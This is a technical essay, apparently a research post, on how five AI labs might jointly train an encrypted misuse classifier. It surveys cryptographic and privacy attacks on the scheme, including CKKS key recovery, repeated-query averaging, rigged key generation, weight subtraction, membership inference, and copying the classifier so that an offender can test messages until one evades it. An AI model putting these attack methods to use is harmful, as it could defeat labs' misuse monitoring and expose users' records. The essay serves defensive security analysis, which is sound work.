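Live screening requires far greater accuracy than HE-OFT has shown. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues considered even that rate an obstacle to using them. That is 3,800 refusals per million queries, compared with 500 for the current system. A shared classifier that mislabelled 1% of harmless messages would flag about 10,000 per million. In HE-OFT's four-class news test, even the merged model that everyone could read misclassified about a quarter of the stories. A misuse classifier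 with a better backbone and a high threshold might do much better, but at first the labs would be wise to use it as one signal among several and not to block users based on it alone.

The decrypted version looks more useful overall because it can find misuse that a lab would otherwise miss. The encrypted version makes sense mainly if the labs decide they cannot accept the leakage from readable weights.

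Neither version would link one offender's accounts at different labs. Someone could ask lab A to write a password-reset email and lab B to build a login page, and the classifier might reasonably label both requests "none". To find the common customer, the labs would have to compare account details separately, for instance by private set intersection, which finds the entries that two secret lists have in common.

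### A precedent in cybersecurity

The closest precedent for a shared misuse classifier comes from cybersecurity, where organisations have a similar problem to the labs. Their records of past attacks would help others defend against hackers, but they also reveal the victim's weaknesses. Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022) used threshold homomorphic encryption to let organisations train detectors on such records together in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*. They worked at the Swiss company Tune Insight, the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse and the university EPFL.

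The system is built around MISP, a widely used platform for recording and exchanging information about cyberattacks. MISP participants normally upload records to a shared or replicated database, and they tend to hold back whatever is sensitive. In the new system, each organisation keeps its records in its own MISP installation and runs a separate program alongside it that holds a share of the key. These programs jointly train a logistic regression model by exchanging encrypted totals over many rounds, and the model stays encrypted afterwards. To classify a new event, an analyst encrypts it, and a key switch returns the answer encrypted under the analyst's own key. With its many rounds of training, the system is closer to POSEIDON than to the five-lab design, which uses a single merge.

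Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues tried three tasks. In the simplest, they used made-up data to count how often each type of malware had appeared across all the organisations, without revealing any organisation's own count.

Their second task was to predict how serious a recorded event was, on a scale of one to four. They took about a million entries from a public MISP feed run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and trained on 90% of them. The model classified 96% of the remaining entries correctly, and encryption did not change the accuracy. However, some of the strongest clues were details that analysts had entered after examining the event, such as whether their analysis was complete. A new event would not have these details yet, so Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues concluded that such a system would be impractical to automate. AI labs could have the same problem if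 their training records included reviewers' notes or showed that an account had later been banned.

The third task was to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues divided a public dataset equally among eight simulated organisations. When data were scarce, joint training was much more accurate than training alone and almost as accurate as pooling the data. With enough data, all three approaches reached the same accuracy. For AI labs, this suggests joint training would help most with rare classes such as biological harm and might add little for common kinds of fraud.

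These results come from easier conditions than the labs would face. The eight organisations were equal slices of one dataset, so they did not disagree about labels or collect their records differently. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues also assumed that every organisation would contribute honest data and follow the protocol. They argued that an organisation caught cheating would damage its reputation and be expelled from the network, which is plausible if the others can detect the cheating.

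The technology has since moved into trials. A press release on Startupticker, a Swiss start-up news site, announced that armasuisse was testing Tune Insight's software with the University Hospital Zürich and other health organisations. The CyberPeace Institute's *A private knowledge discovery platform for non-governmental organizations* describes a pilot in which five charities and similar groups use the company's technology to check whether they have recorded the same indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as a malicious web address. Each group learns which of its indicators others in the network have also recorded, but not which groups recorded them. The pilot matches records and does not train a classifier. Neither announcement gives results.

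MISP Project's *SACTI* (2022) addresses the same problem, presenting a method from the Dutch research organisation TNO for securely adding up threat information and publishing the result on MISP. The more recent *SplitML* uses partly shared intrusion detectors. There is clearly interest in joint detection on encrypted data, but much less evidence about how well it works between real organisations.

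### Could synthetic examples replace the logs?

Perhaps the most serious objection to the plan is that the labs may not need one another's logs. Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on synthetic examples, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks exposed only one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their examples because using more did not improve it. If a lab can generate as many examples as it wants and extra ones don't help, the scarcity of real cases matters less. The labs could instead share their written rules or synthetic examples without encryption.

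This objection is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where experts can list the dangerous knowledge in advance. It is weaker for misuse that nobody would have thought to describe, such as the dating-app network. Once investigators understood that operation, though, they could describe it to other labs, which could then generate their own examples. Pooling real cases helps most when investigators cannot put the pattern into words, or when their lab doesn't want to reveal how it found the case.

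There is also some evidence that synthetic data can mislead. In the denial-of-service dataset, one kind of traffic was almost 5,000 times as common as the other. A standard remedy called SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare kind by filling in points between the real ones. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues trained one classifier on real examples and one on a set that included artificial examples, then tested each on both kinds of data:

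| Training data | Errors on real test data | Errors on synthetic test data |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.50% | 0.14% |
| Partly synthetic | 0.96% | 0.16% |

Training on the artificial examples nearly doubled the errors on real traffic. Someone who also tested on them would have expected an error rate of 0.16%, but the rate on real traffic was six times as high.

SMOTE is much cruder than a language model that writes whole conversations, so the damage to training may not carry over to misuse classifiers. The warning about testing seems to apply more widely, because a synthetic test can contain only the kinds of misuse its makers thought of. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

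The labs could use the same encryption in a far simpler way to measure how much misuse they are missing. They would agree on one classifier trained on synthetic examples, and each lab would run it, unencrypted, on its own confirmed cases. Each lab would then encrypt only two numbers for each class: how many cases it had and how many the classifier missed. If the classifier missed 3 of lab A's 30 biology cases, 6 of lab C's 20 and 1 of lab E's 10, the group would decrypt only the totals, 10 misses in 60 cases. This requires only addition, which takes the least computation of any operation on ciphertexts. The labs would have a concrete reason to train together on real cases only if the miss rate were high.

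## What does the encryption protect, and against whom?

The five labs in the design above are competitors, and the server might belong to one of them or to a cloud company that works for several. Before joining, a lab would want to know what the others could learn about its logs by pooling everything they see. That depends on whether they follow the protocol. A semi-honest party follows it but tries to learn from every message it receives, while a malicious party may also send false messages. Sav and colleagues designed POSEIDON to protect against semi-honest parties, and the main security proof for HE-OFT also covers only these.

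Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that hospitals can reasonably expect semi-honest behaviour from one another, because they know each other, sign agreements beforehand and share interests. AI labs could sign agreements too, but they have more to gain from each other's data than hospitals do.

### What semi-honest parties can learn

In HE-OFT, the server can collude with up to $t-1$ labs, where $t$ is the quorum. With a quorum of five, lab A has protection even if the server and labs B to E share all their records. Kanpak and colleagues proved that the colluders would learn only:

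- the labels for their own queries, up to an agreed number per lab
- whether the group chose to use adapters
- the total number of training examples lab A used
- when each stage finished and when lab A sent a query

They would not learn lab A's logs, its number of examples in each class, its classifier head or the merged head. This does not address what someone could infer about the logs from the labels.

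Cryptographers prove a claim like this by writing a program called a simulator. Given only the items on the list and the colluders' own data, the simulator fabricates every message the colluders would have received from lab A. If no efficient test can distinguish the fabricated messages from the real ones, the real ones contained nothing useful beyond the list, because the colluders could have produced equivalent messages without lab A.

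Ciphertexts are easy to fabricate. The simulator encrypts zero instead of lab A's head, and telling the two apart would mean breaking the encryption. Decryption shares are harder to fabricate because they have to add up to the right result. In the toy example, the ciphertext of the total was (7111, 3234), and A's and B's shares without noise were 9702 and 6163. A simulator given the total of 65 (6500 at the toy's scale) can compute C's share as 6500 − 7111 − 9702 − 6163 = 3538 modulo 10,007. C's real share was 3539. The difference of 1 is the error inside the ciphertext, which the simulator is not given.

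C's smudging noise has to hide that difference. If C adds a random whole number between −1000 and 1000, an observer could tell the real share from the fabricated one only about once in 2,000 tries. But noise of that size can move the answer by up to 10, so a total of 65 might come out anywhere from 55 to 75.

The full proof replaces lab A's messages step by step, starting with the decryption shares. The chance that an attacker notices any of the replacements is at most

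$$K\varepsilon_{\text{share}} + NQ\,\varepsilon_{\text{lab}} + M\varepsilon_{\text{group}}.$$

$K$ is the total number of joint refreshes, decryptions and key switches, and $M$ is the number of ciphertexts the honest parties produce under the shared key. Each of the $N$ labs may send $Q$ queries. Each $\varepsilon$ is the chance of noticing one replacement of the corresponding kind.

The proof assumes that an attacker with $t-1$ key shares cannot tell what a ciphertext contains, even with the evaluation keys. These keys contain values computed from the secret key, such as $s^2$, encrypted under that same key. Cryptographers generally accept that this is safe, but its safety does not follow from the difficulty of ring learning with errors. The proof also assumes that the smudging noise is always much larger than the error it has to hide, and HE-OFT's implementation does not satisfy this assumption.

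### How many labs should it take to decrypt?

The table below shows the trade-off between collusion and vetoes for five labs. The last column is based on the assumption that each lab's key server is available 99% of the time and that outages are independent.

| Quorum | Who could secretly read everything | Labs that can be absent | How often decryption works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any two labs | 3 | over 99.999% |
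| 3 | any three labs | 2 | 99.999% |
| 4 | any four labs | 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | only all five together | 0 | 95.1% |

Short outages would matter little for reviewing flagged cases, which can wait. With a quorum of five, a lab's permanent departure would be more serious, and it might not be voluntary, since a government could order the lab to stop participating.

If the labs decrypt the merged head immediately, a quorum of five seems best, because they all need to be online only briefly. If the classifier will stay encrypted for months, a quorum of four is probably better, although it requires trusting that four labs will not collude against the fifth.

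With a quorum below five, each lab that decrypts also has to know which others are taking part. In the earlier example with straight lines, A multiplied its value by 2 because its partner was B, and it would have used a different number with C. *Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme in which each party can send its decryption share at any time, without knowing who else will respond. Computing a share took 3.7 milliseconds in a group of 512 with a quorum of 16. However, Tulva does not work directly with CKKS, and it needs a trusted dealer to create the key, which is the kind of party the labs want to avoid.

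Cini and colleagues also point out a gap in earlier security definitions that could matter when a lab drops out. Suppose the quorum is four, labs B and C are colluding, and lab D has already sent its share when lab E goes offline. B and C now have three of the four shares they need. They should learn nothing, but Cini and colleagues know of no earlier definition that covers an attacker who sees an unfinished decryption like this. Many assume that the attacker already controls $t-1$ parties, in which case one more share would reveal the message anyway.

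### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

CKKS has a weakness that appears only when someone sees decrypted results. In the toy example, the ciphertext (6606, 1234) decrypts to 4003. Anyone who knows all three numbers can solve

$$6606 + 1234\,s = 4003 \pmod{10007}$$

and find that the secret key is 6. Because CKKS leaves the error in the result, a reader who gets 40.03 has an equation with no unknown error, and such equations are easy to solve even in the real scheme.

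Li and Micciancio turned this into a practical attack in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*. The attacker only watches. They tested the attack on four major software libraries (HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE) with ordinary calculations such as averages, and it recovered the complete key with high probability in very little computing time.

CKKS had passed the standard test for encryption, IND-CPA, in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it is without seeing anything decrypted. Plain CKKS fails a stricter test that Li and Micciancio proposed, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker can also see the decrypted results of honest computations. To pass, a scheme must ensure that these results don't reveal anything the attacker couldn't have calculated from the messages.

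In *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) examined which applications the attack affects and what the libraries could do about it. The attack does not threaten a person who holds the whole key and keeps the results private. It is directly relevant to labs using a threshold scheme, however, because they are supposed to receive results without ever having the whole key.

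Switching to an exact scheme such as BFV would not automatically solve the problem. Exact schemes occasionally decrypt a message incorrectly, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues cite attacks from 2024 that use these failures to recover the key. Threshold versions are especially vulnerable to such attacks.

### How much smudging noise is enough?

The usual defence is to add smudging noise to each decryption share. Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell proved in 2022 that CKKS is secure if the added noise is large enough (recounted in Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, 2024). A common rule for threshold schemes is that the noise should have a standard deviation $2^{\lambda/2}$ times that of the ciphertext's own error. At the usual security level of $\lambda = 128$, the factor is $2^{64}$, which adds 64 bits to every coefficient.

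Following this rule is practical for simple averaging, though Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate that it can easily double the amount of data sent. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* reports tests that followed the rule, in which 16 participants averaged 1.6 million model parameters in 3.9 seconds. With 32 participants and higher precision, averaging took 8 seconds with CKKS and 8.7 with BFV.

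Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid the extra noise in their own averaging protocol by tracking the encryption errors and cancelling them during decryption. This works because averaging only adds the errors together. HE-OFT's server also multiplies and refreshes ciphertexts, which mixes the errors in ways that would be much harder to undo.

In HE-OFT, the ciphertext containing a label has an error of about $2^{12.9}$ with four classes, so the rule requires noise of about $2^{77}$. The scale of the message is only $2^{45}$, so the noise would make the answer unrecoverable. A larger scale and modulus would accommodate the noise but increase all the overheads in the previous section.

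Kanpak and colleagues instead measured HE-OFT with smudging noise only eight times as large as the error in a fresh ciphertext, a setting that the software library uses in its own tests. By the time the server has produced a label, the ciphertext's error is several orders of magnitude larger than a fresh one's. They acknowledge that their proof therefore does not apply to the system they measured. Nobody knows whether an attacker could exploit the error in a single answer, but Kanpak and colleagues describe an attack that uses many answers.

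#### Asking the same question 500,000 times

HE-OFT's server always produces the same output ciphertext for the same encrypted query. If a lab sends one encrypted query many times, only the smudging noise differs between the answers, and averaging them gradually removes the noise.

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, after $81\sigma^2$ repeats the average has a standard deviation of 1/9. Rounding each coefficient to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact value. The server has the ciphertext, so the lab and the server can work together to solve for the key, as in the toy example. They could then read every ciphertext the server has kept, including each lab's head, its class counts and the features of its queries.

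Kanpak and colleagues estimate that this takes about 500,000 repeats with a quorum of ten. Only noise from labs outside the conspiracy hinders the attack, so the same formula gives about 50,000 repeats if four of five labs collude with the server. The lab and the server would still count as semi-honest, because HE-OFT allows a lab to repeat a query. A system that labels a million messages a day would handle 500,000 queries in half a day.

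Kanpak and colleagues call for a check that rejects duplicate queries. A lab could get around it by encrypting the same features again, but the server would then produce a different ciphertext with a different error, so the answers would no longer average to a single value. New queries also weaken the protection, though much more slowly. Doubling the number of decryptions requires half a bit more noise, and the labs have to generate a new key once they have used up their allowance of decryptions.

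They also recommend raising the noise to $2^{25}$. By their formula, the attack would then take around $10^{17}$ repeats. The extra noise does little harm because HE-OFT returns only a class number, which a lab can round to the nearest whole number. In 150 tests, every label was correct and every result was within 0.13 of a whole number. Time and traffic stayed the same.

These measures stop the known attack, but they do not repair the proof. The rule requires noise $2^{64}$ times as large as the ciphertext's error, while noise of $2^{25}$ is only roughly 300 to 4,000 times as large, depending on the number of classes. With noise of $2^{25}$, the proof's upper bound on the attacker's chance of success is above 1, so it provides no security guarantee.

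*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) presents attacks that recover CKKS keys when designers base the smudging noise on the average error instead of the largest possible error. The error sizes for HE-OFT are standard deviations, so the largest errors will be bigger. Labs that want to keep the classifier encrypted should at least use the higher noise and the duplicate check, and preferably a larger modulus too.

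### Labs that break the rules

A malicious lab could attack before any data is encrypted, by waiting to see everyone else's part of the public key before publishing its own. Suppose the agreed random number $p_1$ in the toy example is 1000. Leaving out the small errors, A publishes −3 × 1000 = −3000 and B publishes −5000. C then picks a new secret, 7, and publishes −7000 + 3000 + 5000 = 1000. The three numbers add up to −7000, which is a public key for the secret 7. Only C knows that secret, so C can read everything the others encrypt.

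A and B would find out only when a joint decryption failed, and by then C could have read their uploads. To prevent this, each lab can first publish a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of its contribution. The labs reveal their contributions only after all the commitments are in, when it is too late to change them. This adds one round of messages. Some software doesn't support it, including the packages described in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*.

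Kanpak and colleagues proved that, when the protocol uses commitments and the server is honest, up to $t-1$ malicious labs learn nothing about an honest lab's data beyond the public information and what the answers to their queries reveal. Malicious labs can still spoil the results by submitting a false decryption share. This changes the answer without revealing anything about the honest labs' shares, and the statistical packages give no error message when it happens.

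This second proof also assumes that every message has the correct form. A lab could upload a ciphertext with far too much error, which the smudging noise would fail to hide. It could also send features outside the permitted range, which would make the encrypted comparisons return a number computed from the scores instead of a proper label. Labs could attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a message is well formed without revealing its contents, but HE-OFT does not include them. Even these would not show that a lab had prepared its training examples honestly.

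### A server that requests the wrong decryption

The labs help decrypt whatever ciphertext the server sends them. A malicious server could send them the merged head and claim it was the label for lab B's query. The labs would then re-encrypt the head under lab B's key, and lab B could read it. With four classes, the whole head fits in one ciphertext, so a single request would be enough. The server could expose lab A's original upload to lab B in the same way.

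The other labs cannot recognise the switch by examining the ciphertext. If they could tell an encrypted label from an encrypted head without the key, the encryption would be broken. Kanpak and colleagues proved that this problem affects every protocol in which the parties decrypt whatever ciphertexts a server presents without knowing anything else about the contents.

The labs could instead check how the server produced the ciphertext. If the server refreshes ciphertexts by bootstrapping, its computation always gives the same output for the same input, so another lab can repeat it and compare the results bit for bit. This determinism also makes the repeated-query attack possible. The checker needs copies of the encrypted head and the encrypted query, and it learns which lab sent the query. It also has to check every request, since a single unchecked one could reveal the head. For a million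 labels a day, each checker would need about 650 machines, as many as the server.

Alternatively, the server could attach a proof that it carried out the agreed computation, but HE-OFT does not implement this either. For now, the labs would have to trust whoever runs the server not to cheat.

#### Learning the key from complaints

A malicious server may not need a lab to collude with. Bian, Choe and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* that a server can recover a CKKS key just by observing whether a client accepts its answers. In their set-up, a single client has the whole key. It decrypts each answer, checks that the values are between −1 and 1, and asks again if they are not.

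The attack begins with the public key $(p_0, p_1)$, for which $p_0 + p_1 s$ is close to zero. If the server adds the scale $\Delta$ to $p_1$, the pair decrypts to approximately $\Delta s$. The server now has an encryption of the secret key $s$, which it can compute on but cannot read. It uses a standard step from bootstrapping to move the key's coefficients into separate slots, then sets all but one to zero and multiplies the remaining one by 4.

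The server sends this to the client as if it were an ordinary answer. If the coefficient is 0, the client sees 0 and accepts. If it is 1 or −1, the client sees 4 or −4 and asks again. One more query then reveals the sign.

The attack recovered the whole key in every trial. It took about 6,800 queries and 30 seconds for a key with 4,096 coefficients, and about 109,000 queries and 142 minutes for one with 65,536. Some systems use keys in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, and these are easier to find because the server can test many coefficients at once. A key with 128 non-zero coefficients out of 65,536 took 1,801 queries, plus about 25 minutes of computing to find the signs.

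The attack would probably work on HE-OFT if the server were malicious, although Bian and colleagues did not test a threshold scheme. The server already has the bootstrapping keys it needs. A lab that expected a class number from 0 to 3 and received 9.7 might well resend its query. The shared key of five labs is the sum of five key shares, so its coefficients range from −5 to 5. Using the search that Bian and colleagues describe for larger coefficients, a server would need at most four queries per coefficient, or about 131,000 in a ring with 32,768 coefficients.

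The two measures against repeated queries would not stop this attack. The server adds a fresh encryption of zero to each rigged answer, so no two look alike. To hide a value of 4 from a client that accepts only values up to 1, smudging noise would have to be large enough to spoil honest answers too. IND-CPA-D does not cover the attack either, because it considers only the results of honest computations.

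The client's best defence is to behave the same way whether or not an answer looks valid, so the server learns nothing from the client's reaction. Bian and colleagues also recommend counting rejected answers for each key, because the attack causes an unusual number of them. A proof of correct computation would block the attack completely but make the system much slower.

Labs that decrypt the merged head once and then run it themselves avoid most of these problems, because there are no encrypted queries to repeat and no answers to complain about. Before releasing its decryption share, each lab could repeat the merge to check that the server was presenting the right ciphertext. That should take seconds, provided the labs keep the messages from the two collective refreshes. They could also add the full amount of smudging noise, since only a few ciphertexts would need it. If the noise doubled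 the traffic, as it can for averaging, the upload for a ten-class head would grow from 28 MiB to about 56 MiB.

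## What can be learned from the finished classifier?

Five labs that decrypt only the average of their models will still learn something about one another's logs, because the average depends on those logs. This is true even if the encryption works perfectly and nobody recovers the key, since encryption doesn't prevent the labs from drawing inferences from the decrypted result.

### Recovering one lab's weights

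When the finished classifier head is the average of five labs' heads, any four labs can work out the fifth's by combining their own weights. For example, if the five labs' values for one weight average 0.30, they add up to 1.50. If the values from labs B to E add up to 0.70, lab A's must be 0.80. Repeating this for every weight gives them lab A's whole head. With only two labs, either can work out the other's head alone. If the average is 0.30 and lab B's own weight is 0.25, lab A's is 0.35.

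HE-OFT's weighting by secret class counts makes subtraction harder, but not by much if the labs decrypt the merged head. Suppose training changed one biology weight by 0.8 at lab A, which has 30 biology cases, by 0.5 at lab C, which has 20, and by 0.2 at lab E, which has 10. The merged change is (24 + 10 + 2) / 60 = 0.6. Labs B to E know this result, and they know that 12 of the 36 came from their own 30 cases. If lab A had $n$ cases, its own change must have been

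$$\frac{0.6\,(30+n) - 12}{n} = 0.6 + \frac{6}{n}.$$

The four labs don't know $n$, but it is a whole number and the same for every biology weight, so they can try a short list of candidates. They can also tell whether lab A has any biology cases, because if it had none, the merged change would be exactly 12 / 30 = 0.4. Nobody can do either in HE-OFT as Kanpak and colleagues designed it, because the labs never decrypt the head.

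### What an attacker might look for

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. For a misuse classifier, a match would mean that a lab had kept the conversation and probably that a reviewer had labelled it. An offender could use this to find out whether investigators had noticed a particular account. Someone whose innocent conversation ended up among the suspicious ones could be harmed if others learned it was there.

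A reconstruction attack recovers examples that the attacker has never seen. With a classifier head, the attacker would first recover an example's features, then use the public backbone to work out roughly what the text was.

Property inference means learning facts about the data as a whole, such as what share of a lab's confirmed cases involve fraud. A rival could use this to learn something about the lab's customers. Extraction means copying the classifier by querying it. The copy contains nobody's conversation, but an offender could privately test messages against it until one passed as harmless.

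### Attacks that follow training over many rounds

The best evidence of serious leakage involves attackers who can watch training as it happens. In *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), detection rose from 0.18% with a single snapshot to 25.3% over many rounds. Ten participants trained a small image network on CIFAR-100 for 300 rounds, and the attacker was a server that saw every participant's updates unencrypted.

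Both figures come from older methods, which rely on a model making smaller errors on examples it has trained on. Zhu and colleagues used these methods for comparison, and their own attack found 67.0% at the same false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their attack measures how closely each update points in the direction that training on a given image would push the model, then compares the target's updates with those of the other nine participants, at least eight of whom did not have the image.

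These percentages matter because most of the records an attacker could test were never in the training data. Suppose the attacker tests a million conversations, including all 4,860 training examples from the five-lab design. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false matches. A detection rate of 0.18% would add only about nine true matches, while a rate of 25.3% would add about 1,230, making more than half of all matches correct.

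With encrypted averaging, labs would have the same kind of access as Zhu and colleagues' server only if four of them colluded, because they could then work out the fifth lab's model by subtraction after every round.

A participant can also attack by sending crafted updates. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports that such an attack was 90% accurate at judging membership on Texas100, a standard set of hospital records, compared with 64% for an attack that only watched. Bai, Liu and colleagues found in *United We Defend* that when participants apply defences independently, those defences are ineffective against strong attacks that follow training over time. Merging the models only once removes the sequence of models that these attacks use.

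### Tests on a single merged head

Kanpak and colleagues tested how much HE-OFT's merged heads reveal by giving an attacker the decrypted heads, which is more than any party in their design receives. The attacker built 64 imitation federations, each trained on a random half of the participants' data. For each record, it compared heads trained with and without that record and judged which group the real head resembled. This attack requires similar data, which a rival lab would have in its own misuse logs.

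They report the area under the curve, which is the chance that the attack gives a random training example a higher score than a random example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

| What the attacker had | Task | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| The merged heads | three text tasks | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| A copy fitted to 200,000 labels | three text tasks | 0.48 to 0.50 |
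| Labels for specially crafted queries | three text tasks | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| The merged head and adapters | Banking77 | 0.579 |
| The merged head and adapters | CIFAR-100 | 0.690 |

Comparing the 0.690 with the results near 0.5 would be misleading, because Kanpak and colleagues did not attack the encrypted design on CIFAR-100. Banking77 is the fairer comparison because both the encrypted design and the disclosed model were attacked on it. The attack on the disclosed model reached 0.579. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that attack found 4.3% to 5.3% of the training examples.

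The disclosed model also contained merged adapters. Against the head alone, the attack did no better than chance, even when the attacker could read the weights. This is encouraging for labs that want to decrypt the head and run it themselves. The leak seems to come mainly from sharing the adapters, which have many more trainable parameters than the head and change how the backbone processes text.

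The tests have several limits. Each used about a thousand training examples, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the result depended on two to four of them. The imitation federations varied which records each participant trained on, but not which classes each one held. The averages could also hide a few records that are easy to identify.

#### Why rare classes are more exposed

*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito et al., 2024) studied the same kind of classifier, a linear head on a frozen backbone, but with images. It measured leakage as the detection rate minus the false-positive rate and found that leakage is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as many examples halve it. If that rule carried over to the five-lab design, the biology class (60 cases) would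 leak nearly five times as much as the fraud class (1,400 cases).

The most exposed records are much harder to protect than the average one. Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many examples per class a two-class head needs to keep an attacker with a 10% false-positive rate from detecting more than about 27% of its training examples. On average, 160 are enough, but they extrapolated that the single most exposed record would need 7 million. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, keeping average detection below about 0.27% would take 19,000 examples per class. Nobody will have that many confirmed cases of biological misuse, so the labs can't rely on the number of examples alone to protect that class.

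#### Results on text

*Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (Novak and Abusaqer, 2026) tests a simple attack on two classifiers that sort short sentences into positive and negative. The attack treats sentences on which the classifier has smaller errors as more likely to come from the training data. Its area under the curve was 0.56 against logistic regression on word counts and 0.58 against DistilBERT, a small transformer.

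Even these modest figures may be too high, because the outside sentences came from a separate part of the dataset that was harder for both classifiers. The logistic regression had an average loss (a measure of error) of 0.31 on its training sentences, 0.35 on unused sentences from the same part of the dataset and 0.46 on the outside sentences. Most of the difference that the attack exploited was therefore unrelated to training. One of their remedies, training DistilBERT for two passes instead of three, is still worth copying because it lowered the attack's score from 0.580 to 0.565 and left accuracy practically unchanged.

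The position of the trained layers also affects what an attacker can learn. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) found that a network's last layers reveal the most about membership, while reconstruction depends heavily on the first ones. In one case, encrypting a single layer cut membership leakage by a factor of 17.8, although the experiments deliberately used little training data to make the networks vulnerable. A shared head is a last layer, and the earlier layers, which come from a public backbone, were not trained on the logs. Membership inference is therefore a more likely threat to the labs than reconstruction.

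### Reconstructing an example from the head

In an extreme case, someone can reconstruct a training example's features from a head. Suppose a lab trains on one example with features (0.2, 0.7), in a single step of size 1, and the classifier's error on it is 0.5. Training changes the weights by the error times the features, (0.1, 0.35), and the constant $b$ by the error alone, 0.5. Dividing the first change by the second gives the features, (0.2, 0.7).

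With many examples, the same division gives a weighted mixture of their features. Kanpak and colleagues tried it on all 570 sets of class weights from their three text tasks and scored how closely each mixture matched the direction of real examples, with 1 meaning the same direction. The mixtures scored about 0.16, compared with 0.029 for a random direction. When only one participant had examples of a class, the mixture matched that class better than other classes by just 0.012. The mixtures pointed towards the general region where features lie but did not identify a class or a record.

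A stronger attack recovers training images from small networks on frozen features but fails on linear heads. Its success depends on the ratio of classes to training examples, and the lowest ratio at which it recovered anything was 0.5. In the five-lab design, even lab E has 310 examples for four classes, a ratio of 0.013. To reach 0.5, a lab would have to train on only eight examples.

### Copying the classifier through its answers

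HE-OFT withholds scores because a lab could use them to solve for the head. Suppose a head has two features. A query with the features (0, 0) returns the constant, say 0.1. If (1, 0) returns 0.6 and (0, 1) returns −0.2, subtracting the constant gives the two weights, 0.5 and −0.3. Each answer contains the scores for all classes, so the same queries reveal every class's weights. With $d$ features this takes $d+1$ answers, and Kanpak and colleagues confirmed that 769 were enough to recover HE-OFT's head completely.

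A label shows only which class scored highest, so the attacker has to search for the boundaries between classes. The attacker can start with one input that the classifier labels "fraud" and one that it labels "none", test the midpoint, and keep halving the distance between them. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. Enough boundary points determine everything about the head that affects its labels.

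Kanpak and colleagues measured a simpler attack, which collects labels for varied inputs and fits a new head to them. Copies that agreed with the original 90% of the time took 12,000 queries with four classes, 50,000 with 14 and 200,000 with 77. For $C$ classes and a disagreement rate of $r$, the number of queries was roughly

$$Q \approx \frac{0.4\,C\,d}{r}.$$

Repeatedly halving the gap usually did worse than this at the query budgets they tested, because it uses many queries on nearly identical inputs. They acknowledge that more sophisticated published methods could need fewer queries, so these numbers are not a safe minimum.

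For four classes and 4,096 features, the formula gives about 66,000 queries for 90% agreement. Four colluding labs could split the queries and send about 16,000 each. A lab that sent 10,000 suspicious messages a day for labelling would finish its share in under two days, while one that sent 500 a day would take about a month. Ordinary messages resemble one another, so they would produce a worse copy than inputs chosen for the attack. Even so, a query limit low enough to prevent copying could also block normal use.

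Other defences do not work well with encryption. Many services look for suspicious patterns in the questions, but HE-OFT's server cannot read the questions. The server could return some wrong labels on purpose, but Kanpak and colleagues found that this harms honest users too. In the news task, enough random labels to reduce a copy's agreement to 77% also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 37%, which is worse than always answering with the most common topic.

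If the labs decrypt the head, they all have a perfect copy, and only outsiders have a reason to extract one. When a lab blocks messages based on the classifier, its users can see whether each message was blocked, which is close to seeing its label. An offender with many accounts could use this to try the same extraction attack more slowly.

### Adding differential privacy

Tests can only show that particular attacks fail. Differential privacy limits all attacks on a record by adding random noise to what the labs release. A training method has differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible classifiers,

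$$\Pr[\text{classifier from } D \text{ is in } S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{classifier from } D' \text{ is in } S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The definition limits an attacker's detection rate to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate. Many systems also allow a small exception, called $\delta$.

To achieve this, each lab limits how much any one example can influence training and adds noise to its head before encrypting it. The server adds up the ciphertexts as before, so the encrypted computation takes no longer. Smudging noise cannot replace this added noise because, in HE-OFT's recommended setting, it is only about a millionth of the message's scale, far too small to hide one example's influence on the weights.

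Encryption can reduce the noise the labs need to add. Suppose the sum of five heads needs noise with a standard deviation of 1. If rivals see only the sum, each lab can add noise of 0.45, because independent noise from five labs combines to $0.45 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 1$. Without encryption, each lab would have to add the full 1 to protect its own head, and the noise in the sum would be 2.24.

However, four colluding labs can subtract their own noise along with their own weights, leaving only lab A's noise of 0.45. To prevent this, each lab must add the full amount of noise and give up the saving. *SplitML* includes differential privacy for cases like this, where participants one short of a quorum collude with the server to uncover another participant's weights.

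#### The cost in accuracy

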